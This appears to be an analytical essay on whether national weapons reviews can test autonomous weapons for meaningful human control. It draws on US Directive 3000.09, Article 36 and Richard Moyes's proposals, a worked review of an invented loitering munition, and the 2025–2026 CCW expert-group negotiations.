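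The United States is a different kind of counterexample because it wrote its own standard. Pentagon directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators need training and doctrine that help them understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions. The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and the hardware and software must be tested. In addition to the usual checks, the Department of Defense requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon is exempt.

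So a state can give its reviewers a test for human control without waiting for a treaty. But the American test has some serious weaknesses. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision. It also quoted a Pentagon statement indicating that no weapon had been required to go through the review, which could mean that none had qualified or that officials had granted waivers. The Pentagon has released little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

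The standard can also change quickly. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the new version. Regular updates make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but they mean other countries can't treat the American standard as fixed.

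### Is the law already clear enough?

The main point in dispute is Minor's claim that existing law contains no agreed level of human control. If Britain is right that the law already requires enough control, reviewers do have a test, and the rest of Minor's argument is much weaker.

Moyes saw little value in general assurances that the law applies. In 2019, the CCW's parties adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, the first of which says that international humanitarian law continues to apply to them. In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Moyes called this a "straw man" because no state had argued otherwise. Principle (e) repeats the review duty, and he thought it added nothing useful. It ties the duty to states' existing obligations, and so avoids suggesting that the full duty binds states outside Additional Protocol I.

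Moyes was more positive about principle (g), which calls for risk assessments and measures to reduce risk in the development of any weapon. Because it does not depend on a treaty, he thought it might encourage states to consider unpredictable behaviour and harm that builds up over many attacks. A normal weapons review can easily miss both. But he saw the principle as a possible way to improve how states assess weapons in general, not as an answer to the problems autonomy raises.

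Moyes also argues in the commentary that, even when everyone follows procedure, a commander can be accountable for a weapon through the chain of command without being reasonably responsible for what it did. This could happen if the armed forces authorised the weapon to act in too wide a range of situations. Moyes complained that British and Australian papers described a large system of official checks without answering the central questions about control. He was equally critical of campaigners who say that machines cannot apply the rule on proportionality. The law gives that job to people, so he thinks campaigners should ask whether people can still do it.

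Moyes (2020), in *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response*, used Britain's own statements to argue against its position. He liked much of what British officials had said, including that people could exercise control by limiting a weapon's target profiles, the area and duration of its operation, and the number of times it could use force. They also thought operators should be able to understand how the weapon works. But other states might not agree that existing law requires any of this, and Moyes saw such disagreement as evidence that the law was not adequate.

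This is a good argument against the claim that the law is clear, but it is less convincing as proof that the law is missing something, since states disagree about the meaning of many rules that nobody wants to replace. Britain could reply that the other governments are wrong. Governments might also keep disagreeing about a new treaty, especially if it relied on words like "meaningful" or "sufficient". Still, Britain's reply only helps reviewers who share its reading of the law.

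By the time he spoke to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023, Moyes did not feel "a million miles away" from British officials. He said the main difference was that he wanted international rules. He called reviews "automatically insufficient" because the law behind them was insufficient, but the additions he wanted were simple. Users must understand what will trigger the weapon, and they must be able to limit how long and over what area it operates. When the Bishop of Coventry asked whether existing law would be enough with a layer of interpretation, Moyes first said yes, then added that it needed "additional legal augmentation". He accepted that these rules could be read as simply enabling what the law already says.

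Moyes made an exception for autonomous weapons designed to target people, which he wants to ban. He told the bishop that this ban would be a social precaution, harder to justify as an interpretation of existing law. His example was the sentry guns on the Korean border, which could already target people autonomously, although their operators did not use them that way. A reviewer who applied today's law perfectly might approve autonomous targeting in a closed military zone with no civilians in it, but Moyes would still want to ban it.

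## What shared rule do they propose, and how would reviews work under it?

At Sanremo, Moyes also described how states could reach a common standard if national reviews could not produce one. States would agree on a rule requiring a sufficient level of human judgement and control. Each would review its own new weapons against that rule, and together they would write guidance for the reviewers. In the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's record, he adds that the guidance need not be strict or binding, because the technology varies so much.

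Article 36 developed this sketch in its November 2017 discussion paper. The organisation thought a new duty of human control and national reviews needed each other, though diplomats had often treated the duty and better use of reviews as alternatives. Reviews would apply the duty to each weapon before soldiers received it, and the duty would require reviewers to ask about human control, which nothing specifically required them to do already. Article 36 also hoped that an agreed duty would make reviews more consistent and lead more states to hold them.

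States would have a binding duty to ensure meaningful human control, and they could not use weapons that lacked it. In a background paper for Article 36, *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Moyes begins with two things he expects most people to reject: a machine that applies force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation. So people need some real control, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for however much that turns out to be. Article 36 was willing to use another word, such as "sufficient". It did not ask for absolute control, since nobody knows exactly what an ordinary weapon will do either.

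It broke control down into four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended result, how the weapon works and where it will operate
- human judgement at the right time, with a chance to intervene once the weapon is active
- accountability to a certain standard

The 2017 paper has questions for reviewers under each of these. They are fairly abstract, so it helps to try them on a weapon.

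### An invented weapon goes through review

The Dunnock, a munition, and all the figures here are invented. An army wants to launch six Dunnocks at a time to hunt for tanks over a square of farmland ten kilometres on each side. They can circle for two hours. Their target profile covers any tracked vehicle more than five metres long with a hot engine. Each carries a small charge that pierces armour but scatters few fragments.

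The reviewers start with the technology, asking whether the parts that identify, select and strike targets are predictable, reliable and transparent. Moyes's 2016 paper explains that this means the weapon should respond in expected ways, fail rarely and safely, and be understandable to its users. The reviewers compare the Dunnock's test results with its specification, look at the operators' training, and ask how the weapon classifies something as a target. The Dunnock does well here because an instructor can explain its target profile in one sentence.

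The questions about information are harder. The reviewers ask which military objects fit the target profile and what else fits it, including people. Bulldozers and excavators, for example, are also long, tracked and hot. They ask how the testers checked the profile and what might make it less reliable in other conditions. They ask whether the search area is small enough, and the time short enough, for a commander to judge the likely strikes in advance. Circumstances might change after launch and make a strike pointless or illegal. They also ask whether the warhead suits a weapon whose user doesn't know exactly where it will go off, and here the Dunnock's small charge counts in its favour.

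Suppose every ten square kilometres usually contains one civilian machine that fits the profile, and another starts up there each hour. The reviewers also consider a narrower profile, which also requires a turret and a long gun barrel and fits only one in thirty of these machines.

| Target profile | Search area | Operating time | Civilian machines that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 100 km² | 2 hours | 10 at launch + 20 later = 30 |
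| Broad | 5 km² | 1 hour | 0.5 at launch + 0.5 later = 1 |
| Broad | 8 km² | 15 minutes | 0.8 at launch + 0.2 later = 1 |
| Narrow | 100 km² | 2 hours | 30 ÷ 30 = 1 |

Article 36 observed that a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile, though it did no calculations like these. By this crude calculation, the army can reduce the danger to civilians equally well by narrowing the profile or by reducing the area and time.

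But the count leaves out a lot. A commander can search five square kilometres for the excavator with a camera drone before she launches anything, but she probably can't search a hundred. The narrow profile may also miss a tank under camouflage netting, so the army has a reason to prefer the broad one. The right limits also depend on the place. Moyes points out that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land.

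The reviewers then consider whether the commander can step in. They ask how long the weapon can operate, how many times it can strike, what it reports back, and whether she can switch it off or change its instructions after launch. The Dunnock sends back video only when it is within 15 kilometres of its operator and nobody is jamming the signal, so the reviewers might insist that it shut itself down when it loses contact. Such control matters more on a long flight, because what the commander knew about the farmland at launch may be wrong two hours later.

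The reviewers check that the operating procedures keep the commander responsible for the attack, and that someone is accountable for the weapon's technical performance. They might want a record of who set the search area and who approved the software.

Sensible reviewers would probably allow the broad profile for small areas and short flights, and demand the narrow one for anything bigger.

### How much control is enough?

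Reviewers in another country could make the same calculation and decide to accept five civilian machines, or thirty. Article 36 admits that its questions do not show where control stops being sufficient. It wanted a rule flexible enough for weapons not yet designed and for very different operating environments. Reviewers would weigh the answers together, and they could still conclude that some technology never allows enough control, whatever procedures are used with it.

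Many laws work this way. Drivers have to take reasonable care, for example, and no statute lists the right speed for every bend. People have a decent idea of what reasonable care means because courts have decided many cases about careless drivers and published their reasons. But weapons reviewers have no court above them and mostly publish nothing, so a vague standard could stay vague for a long time.

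Moyes's standard could also loosen over time. In his 2016 paper, he objects that autonomous weapons might stretch the legal idea of an "attack" and so undermine the tests that reviewers apply to them. The word "meaningful" in his own standard can stretch in a similar way if reviewers approve a search of 5 square kilometres this year and 20 the next. Firm minimum requirements, like the ones Moyes later described to the House of Lords, would be harder to stretch.

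The questions would still be useful without a fixed limit. An army that wants to search 100 square kilometres would have to explain how a commander can understand what is in that area, and someone would have to record that excavators fit the target profile. But if the review stays secret, only the ministry that wants the weapon will read the explanation.

Article 36 had criticised the secrecy of national reviews for years, yet its proposal leaves the same national offices to apply the new rule. The 2017 paper mentions "recognised challenges" with reviews but doesn't propose disclosing their findings or having outsiders check them. Its questions about accountability concern commanders and the weapon's technical performance, not the reviewers. Minor had asked for independent enforcement a year earlier, so the organisation had a remedy available. It may have left this out to win over governments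 that liked reviews as they were.

The proposal therefore gives reviewers something to test for without giving outsiders a way to check that they did. A binding duty would help a little, because outsiders can sometimes see how an army uses a weapon. If a Dunnock hit an excavator 90 minutes after launch, other governments could argue that its user had broken the rule, whatever the secret review had concluded, though by then someone in the excavator may have died.

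### Could states share good practice instead?

Governments that don't want a treaty could still compare how they review autonomous weapons. Australia convened expert meetings for this purpose in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025, where officials presented their national practices.

Britain likes this approach. When the group of experts debated a draft paragraph on legal reviews on September 2, 2026, the British delegate said the paragraph was valuable particularly because it encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily. She thought this could build international confidence in the standards that reviewers apply, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

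Ukraine's delegate pointed out in the same debate that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective reviews, while some states party to it have none. This is a fair argument for sharing practice, since states don't always carry out their treaty duties. But Ukraine called reviews an emerging international standard and concluded that the group should keep the paragraph because it might help that standard develop.

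States can begin sharing practice without waiting for a consensus, and sharing could reach reviewers in countries that would never join a treaty. An experienced reviewer could teach a new one to make a table like the Dunnock's. But an exchange can't oblige the new reviewer's ministry to take the result into account. Article 36 made much the same objection in 2017, when it argued that without a legal obligation there would be no specific basis for requiring reviewers to consider human control.

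National reviews and a shared rule can work together, and the guidance Moyes wanted would presumably draw on what reviewers had learned. Minor worried that states would improve their reviews instead of negotiating a rule.

### What have states agreed so far?

In February 2025, Article 36 commented on the group of experts' draft in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*. It thought the draft was a good basis for a treaty but lacked two major things: a clear requirement that users adequately understand a weapon and its likely effects where they use it, and a serious treatment of weapons that target people. The note does not mention weapons reviews. Because it is short, this doesn't prove that the organisation had lost interest in them, but its main request was now about what users must understand.

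By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained much of what Moyes and his colleagues had wanted on control. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for an autonomous weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They can do this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.

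The same draft says that states should conduct legal reviews and encourages them to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also calls for a review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. That would have partly answered the question about software updates. But under the draft, reviewers would test weapons against international law, and the measures on human control appear separately. Reviewers would have to test for those measures only if states made them law.

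In March, the Stop Killer Robots campaign (2026) asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section containing the reviews, because it wanted that section's requirements to become the basis for legal rules.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. By then the draft said that states "must" hold legal reviews, in accordance with their obligations under international law. A delegate from Utrecht University welcomed the stronger verb because most states already have such an obligation. But the verb changes less than it seems to, because the chair had reworded the paragraph to address concerns about differing national obligations, as he told delegates according to the United Nations transcript of September 3. Another United Nations transcript records that hours before the adoption, Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, said it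 understood the paragraph to mean that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. On that reading, the paragraph creates no new duty for states that were not already required to review weapons.

Article 36 had somewhat more success with its request about understanding. The chair had decided it was difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, so he changed the text to ensure only that they can understand it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records that, when he presented the adopted report a week later, he said its risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than what Article 36 had requested, because an army could field a weapon that its soldiers are able to understand but don't.

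The final report also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But the group removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Those words had covered most of Article 36's first element. Two days earlier, the Utrecht delegate had argued that the draft already covered much of their substance elsewhere. A ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, for instance, in practice requires predictability.

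The ICRC had already complained in August that the draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore a provision from earlier drafts that limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning but an ordinary bus by the afternoon, so a weapon that searches for buses could easily strike at the wrong time. This limit on targets would narrow target profiles everywhere instead of leaving the matter to each country's reviewers.

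In November, the CCW's parties had to decide what to do with the text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. On November 21, the parties agreed to hold further talks, aiming to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether these would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) described the outcome as weakened by Russia's opposition, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised the lack of any firm commitment.

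If the talks produce a binding rule on human control, reviewers in the states that accept it will have to test whether weapons allow that control. Otherwise, each government can decide whether its reviewers do this. Even a binding rule might not settle how much control a weapon needs. Russia said in September that human control was important, but that states should choose its specific forms and methods for themselves.
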